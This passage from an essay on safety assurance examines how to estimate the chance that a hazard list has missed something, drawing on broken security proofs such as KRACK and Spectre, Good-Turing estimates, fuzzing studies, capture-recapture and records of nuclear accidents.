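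Analysts also learn from accidents. Once a dead sensor has destroyed one plant and investigators have published the cause, other teams can add dead sensors to their lists. Forber and Godfrey-Smith's point about communities seems stronger for hazards than for theories, because an explosion gets attention, while a wrong theory can survive for a century without hurting anyone. But analysts learn this way only about hazards that have already caused trouble and that someone traced correctly, and each new design can bring hazards that no earlier plant had.

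Stanford's reply about conservatism also applies to hazard analysis. Teams that work from the same published checklist share its gaps, and a supplier paying for the analysis gains little from finding a new hazard that delays the licence. Computer security has a partial remedy, because outside researchers can build a reputation by finding attacks that others missed. Few outsiders have the access or the motive to search for missed hazards in a chemical plant.

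Finally, a missed hazard counts only if it can occur where the system is used. An attack that needs a dishonest user is irrelevant to a network with no such users, and a leak between two programs is irrelevant to a computer that runs only one. This makes the first premise harder to establish, because someone has to show both that an analyst missed the hazard and that it could occur in service.

### Three proofs and what they left out

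The best evidence for that premise would be cases in which people proved something about a system, but an event outside their model then defeated its purpose. Computer security has several famous examples.

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. She returns his number, encrypted for Bob. Only Alice could have read it, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her. *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), by Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham, uses a formal logic to derive by hand that Alice and Bob would each end up with a secret that the other believed only the two of them shared.

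Gavin Lowe found in 1995 that Bob could be wrong about who he was talking to. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it to him, pretending to be Alice. Mallory can't read Bob's reply, but forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Mallory's own reply, decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Mallory, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Bob can prevent this by including his name in his reply, so that Alice can see it didn't come from Mallory.

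Dishonest users were already a known hazard. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao had included them in a well-known model of attackers in 1983, and the 1989 paper warns that its logic does not cover untrustworthy participants. But nobody seems to have thought of this particular attack until 17 years after the protocol appeared.

The second proof concerns WPA2, for many years the usual security standard for Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, and both then install a key for encrypting data. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), by Changhua He and colleagues, proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who the two parties are. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, showed how to attack the encrypted data despite these guarantees.

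If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. Many phones then installed the same key again, which reset the counter that numbers the encrypted packets. The key and the counter together determine the stream of digits used to encrypt each packet, so after a reset the phone encrypted new packets with streams it had already used. An attacker could force this by blocking the fourth message. Anyone who knew the contents of one packet could then work out the contents of another encrypted with the same stream.

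The theorem was still true, since the attack never reveals the key. Vanhoef and Piessens explain that the proof's model leaves out when a device should install the key, so it does not rule out installing it twice. Cryptographers already knew that reusing a counter is dangerous, and the standard called for resending lost messages, but people had apparently missed the danger of combining the two. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an unconceived hazard.

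The third proof, which Toby Murray and colleagues completed in 2013, is machine-checked, unlike the other two. It shows that the verified kernel seL4, when suitably configured, prevents information in one partition of a computer from leaking into another. The proof excludes timing channels, as they state in their paper, and its model does not represent how long operations take. A program can learn about its neighbours by measuring how long its own memory accesses take, because the programs share the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

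This omission was deliberate. Butler Lampson had described related leaks in 1973, and members of the seL4 group published their own measurements of timing channels on the kernel in 2014. In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they will be needed. The processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, which a program can detect by timing its memory accesses, allowing it to read data it should never see. Engineers who had excluded "timing channels" in 2013 had named the right category, but these attacks surprised most of the industry.

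In two of the three cases, then, the unconceived attack fell within a known exclusion. The assumptions behind a proof are therefore a good place to look for missing hazards. For example, the proof for the pressure controller assumes that the sensor is accurate to within a bar. This excludes every cause of a larger error, but the engineers may have thought of only two or three. An assessor who finds this assumption should ask what could make it false, rather than assume that somebody has already dealt with those hazards.

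These cases show that capable people sometimes miss important ways a system can fail, even when they have a proof, but not that this is typical. All three are famous because somebody found an attack, so Ruhmkorff's complaint about biased samples applies to them as much as to Darwin. They also involve attackers, who search for gaps in a model, whereas most hazards in a plant arise by chance.

### A search that finds nothing

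Suppose the controller's analysts keep looking for another hazard and fail to find one. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) gives a mathematical defence of a similar inference in science: when a theory has little direct evidence, failure to find an alternative can count as evidence for it. For decades, physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, partly because they had found no other satisfactory account. Experimenters at CERN detected the Higgs boson, which the mechanism predicts, in 2012.

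A theory makes no predictions about whether scientists will find a rival to it, so their failure can support it only indirectly, through the number of rivals that exist. If there are few, a search is more likely to find nothing, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to be adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Dawid and colleagues prove that an empty search raises the probability that the theory is adequate under these conditions:

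- Once the number of alternatives is known, the result of the search says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Having more alternatives never makes an empty search more likely, and a harder search never makes it less likely.
- Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
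- The assessor is unsure how many alternatives there are, and thinks that for at least two of the possible numbers, the larger would make both an empty search and an adequate theory less likely.

The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided that the assessor isn't certain of it.

Most of these conditions are unnecessary if the only claim is that the list of hazards is complete. If it is complete, a search that raises no false alarms is certain to find nothing, so an empty search can't count against completeness. How strongly an empty search supports completeness depends on how likely the search was to find a missing hazard, just as the value of a clean record depends on how likely an unlisted hazard was to spoil it.

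Usually nobody knows how good the search for missing hazards was, and finding nothing is evidence about that as well as about whether the list is complete. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that some hazard is missing and, independently, even odds that the plant is hard to analyse. The search would find a missing hazard 90% of the time in an easy plant and 10% of the time in a hard one. If it finds nothing, the probability that the list is complete rises from 50% to 67%, but the probability that the plant is hard to analyse also rises, from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find an alternative to a theory sometimes supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for us more than it supports the theory.

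A regulator, however, wants to know whether the vessel will burst, and the conditions matter to that question. The difficulty of analysing a plant is probably related to the number of ways it can fail, because having many interacting parts increases both. Difficulty can also bear directly on safety, since poor records make a plant harder to analyse and owners who keep poor records may also neglect maintenance.

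A review that finds no new hazards can raise the estimated chance of an accident. Suppose half of all plants keep good records. A review of one of these plants has a 90% chance of finding a minor new hazard, and 1% of them eventually have a burst vessel. The other half keep poor records, so a review has only a 5% chance of finding a new hazard, and 5% of them eventually have a burst. Before the review, a plant of unknown type has a 3% chance of a burst. If the review finds nothing, there is a 90% chance that the plant keeps poor records, and the chance of a burst rises to 4.6%. An assessor can avoid mistaking an empty review for evidence of safety by checking the records first.

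Another difficulty is how to count alternatives. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that differ only in the value of a parameter as one theory, which makes it more plausible that there are few alternatives. But a difference in a parameter's value can itself be the hazard, as when a vessel bursts at 75 bar instead of 100.

Someone can be almost sure that a list is missing only a few hazards and still have an infinite expected number of missing hazards, if the remaining probability is spread thinly enough over very large numbers. An assessor who reports only the average number of missing hazards could therefore mislead readers even about what they themselves believe.

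A hazard search probably meets the conditions best for a small, well-documented part, such as the controller's input reader, that several independent teams have examined for years, and worst for a new kind of plant that one team has reviewed for two weeks. But assessors are more likely to need the argument for the new plant.

### Whose failures to count

To turn Stanford's historical argument into a probability, an assessor has to decide which past failures resemble the present case, so the argument needs a reference class of its own. Magnus considers what would follow if scientists had missed an alternative in 90% of case studies, which would suggest a 90% chance that they have missed one in the next case. He doubts that this inference will work, because the obstacles that stop scientists from listing every alternative vary from field to field, so the cases are unlikely to form a homogeneous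 class. Dawid and colleagues are more optimistic but face the same difficulty. They suggest estimating how many alternatives a theory has from the record of similar theories in the same research programme, which requires deciding which theories are similar.

Whether we count people or lists matters as much as which field we choose. Magnus prefers to count scientists because it is unclear how to count theories. But suppose that each of 100 teams has written ten hazard lists, and that each list independently has a 10% chance of missing something important. About 65 of the teams will have missed something at least once, so analysts will typically have missed a hazard at some point, even though any particular list still has only a 10% chance of being incomplete. An assessor who used 65% as the probability that the controller's list is incomplete would overstate it more than sixfold.

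The number of misses among the three security cases similarly depends on what counts as a miss. All three qualify if an unforeseen attack inside a known exclusion counts, but the Wi-Fi handshake may be the only one if the omission must be wholly unforeseen. The count also depends on when it is made. Anyone surveying protocol proofs in 2010 would have put the Wi-Fi proof among those that had held up, because the attack didn't appear until 2017.

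In his later paper, Ruhmkorff discusses a more promising way to form a class, by grouping cases according to how people worked instead of by subject. John Ioannidis did this for medical research when he linked unreliable findings to features such as small samples and a bias towards publishing positive results. For hazard lists, the features might include how long the team searched, whether outsiders took part, and whether anybody had a reason to want the list short. To use this method, researchers would need many old lists, including those that later proved adequate, but the famous cases are almost all failures.

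Without such a count, the regulator can't tell from the history whether the prior should be 5% or 50%. But the history does support Rowbottom's challenge, because careful people have often wrongly believed they had thought of everything. A supplier who wants the regulator to cap the prior at 10% should therefore give a reason specific to this list.

Ruhmkorff tentatively allows scientists to be optimistic before the evidence is in, partly because people may work harder on a theory they believe. He compares them to masons who start a cathedral knowing they will not live to see it finished. That reason for optimism doesn't apply to a regulator, who must decide on the plant before the evidence arrives and whose mistakes would harm the people living near it.

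## Can the rate of past surprises be used to predict the next one?

A supplier who can't say why a hazard list is complete might offer statistics instead. Several methods estimate how much a sample has missed, and software engineers have tried them on bugs. Suppose the makers of shutdown controllers have pooled 400 failure reports and sorted them by cause. Most causes appear many times, but 12 appear only once. The chance that the next report has a previously unrecorded cause is then about 12/400, or 3%.

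### Causes that appear once

I. J. Good, who took part in the discussion with Savage about "something else", published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds of event not yet seen. Of the 400 reports, 12 have a cause that appears in none of the other 399. If the next report is like one drawn at random from the pile, its cause will therefore be new about 3% of the time. The method doesn't require knowing how many causes exist or how common each one is.

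The method assumes that reports are independent and come from a population that doesn't change. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to beta testing, in which users try a program before its general release. They use the same fraction as an upper bound on the share of future users who will encounter an undiscovered defect, but the bound holds only on average. When they simulated 25 reports from a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in nearly half of the runs.

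An assessor who wants more confidence has to add a margin for bad luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a standard formula for this as a baseline. With n reports and a permitted chance δ of being wrong, the margin is

(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n).

For 400 reports and 95% confidence, the margin is 25 percentage points, so the upper bound is 28% instead of 3%. Reducing the margin to 1 percentage point would require about 255,000 reports, and reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would require about 2.6 billion.

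Better formulas can only partly solve the problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that for every estimator there is some population on which its percentage error does not shrink to zero, however large the sample grows. The error guaranteed by the proof is tiny, so this limit matters more in principle than in practice. Rare causes are the bigger problem in practice. A cause responsible for one failure in 1,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing in 400 reports, and if every cause in the reports appears at least twice, the estimated share of failures from unseen causes is zero.

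### Three per cent of reports

The 3% is a share of reports, not the chance that the new controller is wrong. To estimate that chance, an assessor also needs to know how often controllers produce reports. If each produces one every five years, and the new controller is like the others, there is about a 0.6% chance per year of a report with a new cause. That cause might be trivial, or unrelated to the specification, such as a broken wire. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that their estimate gives a crash at the sign-in screen the same weight as a cosmetic glitch. The figure also leaves out failures that nobody notices, because they produce no reports.

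The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the causes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good's method to judge whether a machine-learning system has enough data about the conditions it will meet, treats the definition of a "kind" of condition as a key step. Researchers found 20 specification errors, on the narrow definition, in the eleven whole systems they searched. If an assessor sorts these errors into "misstated" and "incomplete", both kinds presumably appear several times and the estimated missing mass is 0%, but if the assessor describes each error in full detail, every one is unique and the estimate is 100%. An assessor who wants a particular figure could probably find a classification between these two that produces it.

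Bug archives make this prediction harder because people usually file a bug once, however many users run into it, so nearly every entry looks unique. For this reason, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested their method only on simulated data, and they recommend using crash reports that users' machines send automatically.

They also argue that defects hidden behind other defects can't spoil the estimate, because users who crash at the sign-in screen never reach whatever lies beyond it. But once somebody fixes that crash, those users will go further and may meet defects that could not have been in the old reports. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that the estimate covers only the program as it was when the reports came in. This is a problem for safety engineers, who collect reports mainly to fix defects.

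### Tests on real programs

Researchers have checked Good's method most thoroughly on fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer can keep running after the estimate is made, so researchers can compare the prediction with what the fuzzer finds next. Because undiscovered bugs are hard to count, testers usually estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code, which should be at least as high as the chance that it will reveal a new bug.

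Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, made the comparison on four programs in which a day of fuzzing could find bugs. Good's method overestimated the risk by a factor of about 125 to 3,600, partly because runs reach pieces of code in groups. In one of their examples, a single run takes a new branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces at once, which raises the estimated "probability" from 0.04 to 10.2. Their own version counts the runs that reached something unique, rather than the unique pieces, and its estimates were 40 to 350 times too high.

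Failure reports can also come in groups. If one plant's botched upgrade produced all 12 unique reports about controllers, those reports are closer to one surprise than to 12.

Estimates can also be too low, which is less safe than overestimating. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that when a fuzzer learns from its earlier results, its chance of hitting a given bug rises, so the usual estimators substantially understate the risk. In Lee and Böhme's later tests, one method meant to correct for this still put the chance of reaching new code at least 100 times too low on every program, and typically about 2,600 times too low. Attackers learn as well, so the rate of surprises in last year's attacks may be a poor guide to this year's.

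A software company with millions of automatic crash reports could still use the method to decide when to stop testing. But the pressure controller's assessor has far fewer reports, and wants to know about an event that may not appear in any of them.

### Two teams in the same plant

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on lists of hazards. Suppose two teams analyse a plant separately. The first finds 20 hazards, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so presumably it found half of all hazards, which puts the total at 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves an estimated 5 that neither found.

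The figure is rough. With 8 hazards in common instead of 10, the same calculation gives a total of 37.5, with about 10 still missing. More seriously, the method assumes that a hazard one team found is no easier than average for the other team to find. Suppose the plant has 20 obvious hazards, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 obscure ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. Each team will find about 22 hazards, with about 16 in common. The estimated total is then about 30, which implies that only two hazards are missing, when the actual number is about 72.

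Two teams with different training can produce the opposite error. If one consists of chemists and the other of electricians, they will find few of the same hazards and the estimated total will be too high. Teams that work from the same checklist and drawings are probably more common, though. Hazards that neither team could have recognised do not affect the estimate, however many there are.

Software engineers have used capture–recapture on code inspections for decades. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe a later version by Bucholz and Laplante, which used bug reports from users after a program's release. Bucholz and Laplante conceded that their method couldn't account for defects that appear too rarely for anyone to report.

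In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) tested a related estimator from ecology, which infers the total number of species from how many have been seen once and how many twice. He fuzzed six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours each, and estimated how many paths through each program the fuzzer could reach. For four programs, it took 12 hours or less for the estimate to come within 10% of the number of paths found by the end. After six hours on OpenSSL, an encryption library, the fuzzer had found 1,041 paths and the estimated total was about 1,200, but by 48 hours it had found 1,356. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the estimate after 48 hours was about 9,900, but an 800-hour experiment found more than 10,800.

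Böhme points out that the estimator's inventors designed it as a lower bound, and it comes out too low when some of the rare kinds are much rarer than others, as is surely true of hazards. An assessor can reasonably use such an estimate to show that a list is incomplete, since two teams whose findings barely overlap have clearly not found everything, but a small estimate is weak evidence that few hazards remain.

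### When the argument is wrong

A safety case that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives that figure on the assumption that its own argument is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg propose a correction. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Rushby's calculation for perfect and imperfect software has the same form, except that his first product is zero. Suppose the controller's supplier claims that the vessel has one chance in a billion of bursting in a year. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and a flaw would mean one chance in 100 of a burst, the corrected figure is

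10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-2 × 10^-3,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the supplier's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second product. The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Claimed chance of disaster | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
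| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 991 |

The second row has a real precedent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same reasoning to the courts, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40. He had co-written a safety analysis of CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. A calculation that gives 10^-40 is no safer to rely on than one that gives 10^-9 unless it is also less likely to be wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an online essay, illustrates this with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A sensible person's doubt about that result would be almost entirely doubt about the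 model.

One objection is that a flawed risk estimate could be too high as easily as too low. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero can be too high by only a tiny amount, but too low by much more. They also accept that their own argument might be wrong. Suppose their correction would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Somebody who thinks there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong should still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

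A second argument can shrink the correction, but not to zero. If the engineers test the vessel with water every year, a mistake in the controller's specification won't affect the test's result. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

### Retracted papers

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract scientific papers. Cokol and colleagues had found a raw rate of 6.3 in 100,000 in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They then used a statistical model to estimate what the rate would be if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and got between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted, and they warn that the rate may differ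 between fields.

The adjusted figure is between 16 and 160 times the raw one, so most of it comes from the model. The class also contains a lot of fraud, which Ord and colleagues explicitly set aside. They cite Nath and colleagues' finding that most retractions are for honest mistakes. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* reports that Nath and colleagues found unintentional errors in 62% of 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002, and misconduct in 27%. But *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals* reports a larger count by Fang and colleagues, in which error accounted for only 21% of 2,047 retractions and misconduct for 67%. With Fang's 21%, the range for honest flaws drops to between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500.

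A third count, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, attributes 20% of retractions to alleged misconduct and 43% to loss of faith in the data or their interpretation. It covers more fields than the other two, and the proportions probably also depend on how people read vague retraction notices.

The retraction rate also changes over time. It rose from about 0.05% of papers in 2007 to about 0.2% in 2022, according to *Research integrity within systematic reviews*, and one group of journals has been retracting more than 10,000 papers for fabrication, manipulated peer review and similar misconduct. An assessor who used the 2022 rate instead of the 2007 rate would judge the pressure controller's safety case four times as likely to be flawed, because of fake biology papers unrelated to the controller.

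This is the reference class problem again, and retracted papers seem a poor class for a verified system. Ord and colleagues themselves divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and a retraction rate combines errors in all three. A proof tool removes most mistakes in the calculations, but it doesn't correct a model that leaves out temperature or a theory that is wrong about how steel ages.

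Their other evidence for calculation errors, that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, is even less relevant to a machine-checked proof. They also consider a safety argument of about 30 steps for an earlier collider, the RHIC in the United States, and calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error in the argument. Counting steps could work for the informal parts of a safety case, such as the assumptions about the sensor and the steel, if anybody knew the error rate per step.

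The RHIC argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. But their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion per year, compared with two in a billion before. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and this affects P(X given not A). That probability is as hard to assess as the catch-all's likelihood, for the same reason.

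Both factors have to come from the same reference class. Ten of the eleven verified systems (91%) had specification errors, but most of those errors were much less serious than the flaws Ord and colleagues have in mind. Multiplying 91% by a one-in-100 chance of disaster would combine the frequency of all specification errors, including minor ones, with a level of danger suited only to serious flaws.

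### Predicted and observed accidents

It would be better to compare past risk assessments with what happened afterwards. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) describe such a comparison for the Space Shuttle in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. NASA's analysts listed ways the vehicle could be lost and added up their probabilities. Early in the programme, the listed causes accounted for only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. Both accidents that destroyed Shuttles involved interactions between parts. In one, hot gas escaping from a booster damaged the fuel tank, and in the other, foam from the tank punctured a wing.

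Everett and Dezfuli suggest working backwards from the record of similar systems. If a system's total probability of failure is T and the listed causes account for K, and listed and unlisted causes are independent, then the unlisted causes account for

(T − K) / (1 − K).

Launch vehicles have reportedly done no better than about one failure in 200 launches. Suppose the engineers of a new rocket list every cause of failure they can think of and estimate a total probability of one in 2,000. If the rocket is only as reliable as the best of its predecessors, unlisted causes have a probability of 0.45%, nine times that of the listed ones. An advantage of this method is that it estimates the probability of unlisted causes without having to describe them. However, all of its information about those causes comes from the historical failure rate, so the estimate is only as good as the comparison with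 earlier rockets. Verified shutdown controllers have no historical failure rate to start from.

Nuclear power has a longer record. In 1975 a study for American regulators, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. That rate predicts 0.7 accidents over this period, but there had been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the study was right, the chance of three or more was about 4%.

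How bad this looks for the study depends on what one counts. Rasmussen's team examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American plants have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one at the predicted rate is about one in five. Counting the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately would make the study look much worse, although a single tsunami caused all three melts. Including partial melts, such as the two at Saint-Laurent in France, would also make it look much worse. Stopping the count in 2011 is unfair to the study, because people do this calculation after an accident. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which raises the 4% to about 8%.

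The worldwide record is still some evidence that the study was too optimistic, and strong evidence against a figure of one in a million for reactors in general. It can't show whether a particular plant's figure is right. It also doesn't separate hazards that analysts left out from those they listed but underestimated, such as a tsunami higher than they assumed.

### Writing the doubt down

Some safety engineers think it is a mistake to ask for a number. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, an approach in which people writing a safety case look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim in it might be false. They then refute each one, change the design, or record it as a remaining doubt and explain why it is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities for some purposes, but the argument must first withstand the defeaters.

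For the pressure controller, one entry might read, "The reading matches the pressure in the vessel, unless the sensor has frozen." An engineer who reads this can fit a heater or a second sensor, but couldn't act on a 1% probability of specification error alone.

In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) describe how doubts get lost. At an imaginary meeting before a flight trial, somebody asks whether a piece of equipment will work in a certain flight profile. The project managers knew this information was missing but never followed it up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too much to do, but isn't sure that it matters and keeps quiet. Nobody at that meeting could have put a sensible probability on either concern, and waiting for one could have meant losing both. Leong and colleagues suggest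 recording such doubts and returning to them as the project goes on. They also provide a checklist of possible causes from more than 30 safety-related topics, but warn against relying on it too much.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defeaters in ten papers, which contained six safety arguments, into seven groups: faulty logic, conditions of use, weak evidence, requirements, structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty. Specification errors mostly belong with requirements, which can be missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent. The errors of logic include "pseudo-precision", such as declaring a drone safe because gusts are forecast at 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. A supplier who claims a one-in-a-billion risk based on a hazard list is arguably making the same error.

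Six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the taxonomy with users. They worry that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of anything new. Their last group also includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that might confuse a drone's obstacle detector. Nobody can refute that possibility or design around it, so it is no more useful in a log than the catch-all.

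The main reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a regulator weighs expected harms against benefits, and a burst vessel would do 10,000 times as much harm as a year of running the plant does good. Licensing the plant for a year then makes sense only if the chance of a burst that year is below one in 10,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in risk management, because doing nothing is also a choice.

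This seems right, but it shows less than it may appear to, because the regulator only has to judge whether the risk is above or below the line. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the information theorist Alon Orlitsky mentions two prominent thinkers who disagreed about whether nuclear war has a yearly probability but agreed that the risk was too high. A regulator who follows a different rule, such as refusing any design in which a single fault could burst the vessel, may not be committed to a probability at all.

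A log of doubts is much more useful for deciding what to fix than for deciding when to stop. Suppose the controller's log has 40 open entries and a rival's has 15. The rival may have the safer design, or its engineers may have spent less time looking for problems. To choose between the two controllers, the regulator has to judge how likely the entries are to matter and how much each team has probably missed.
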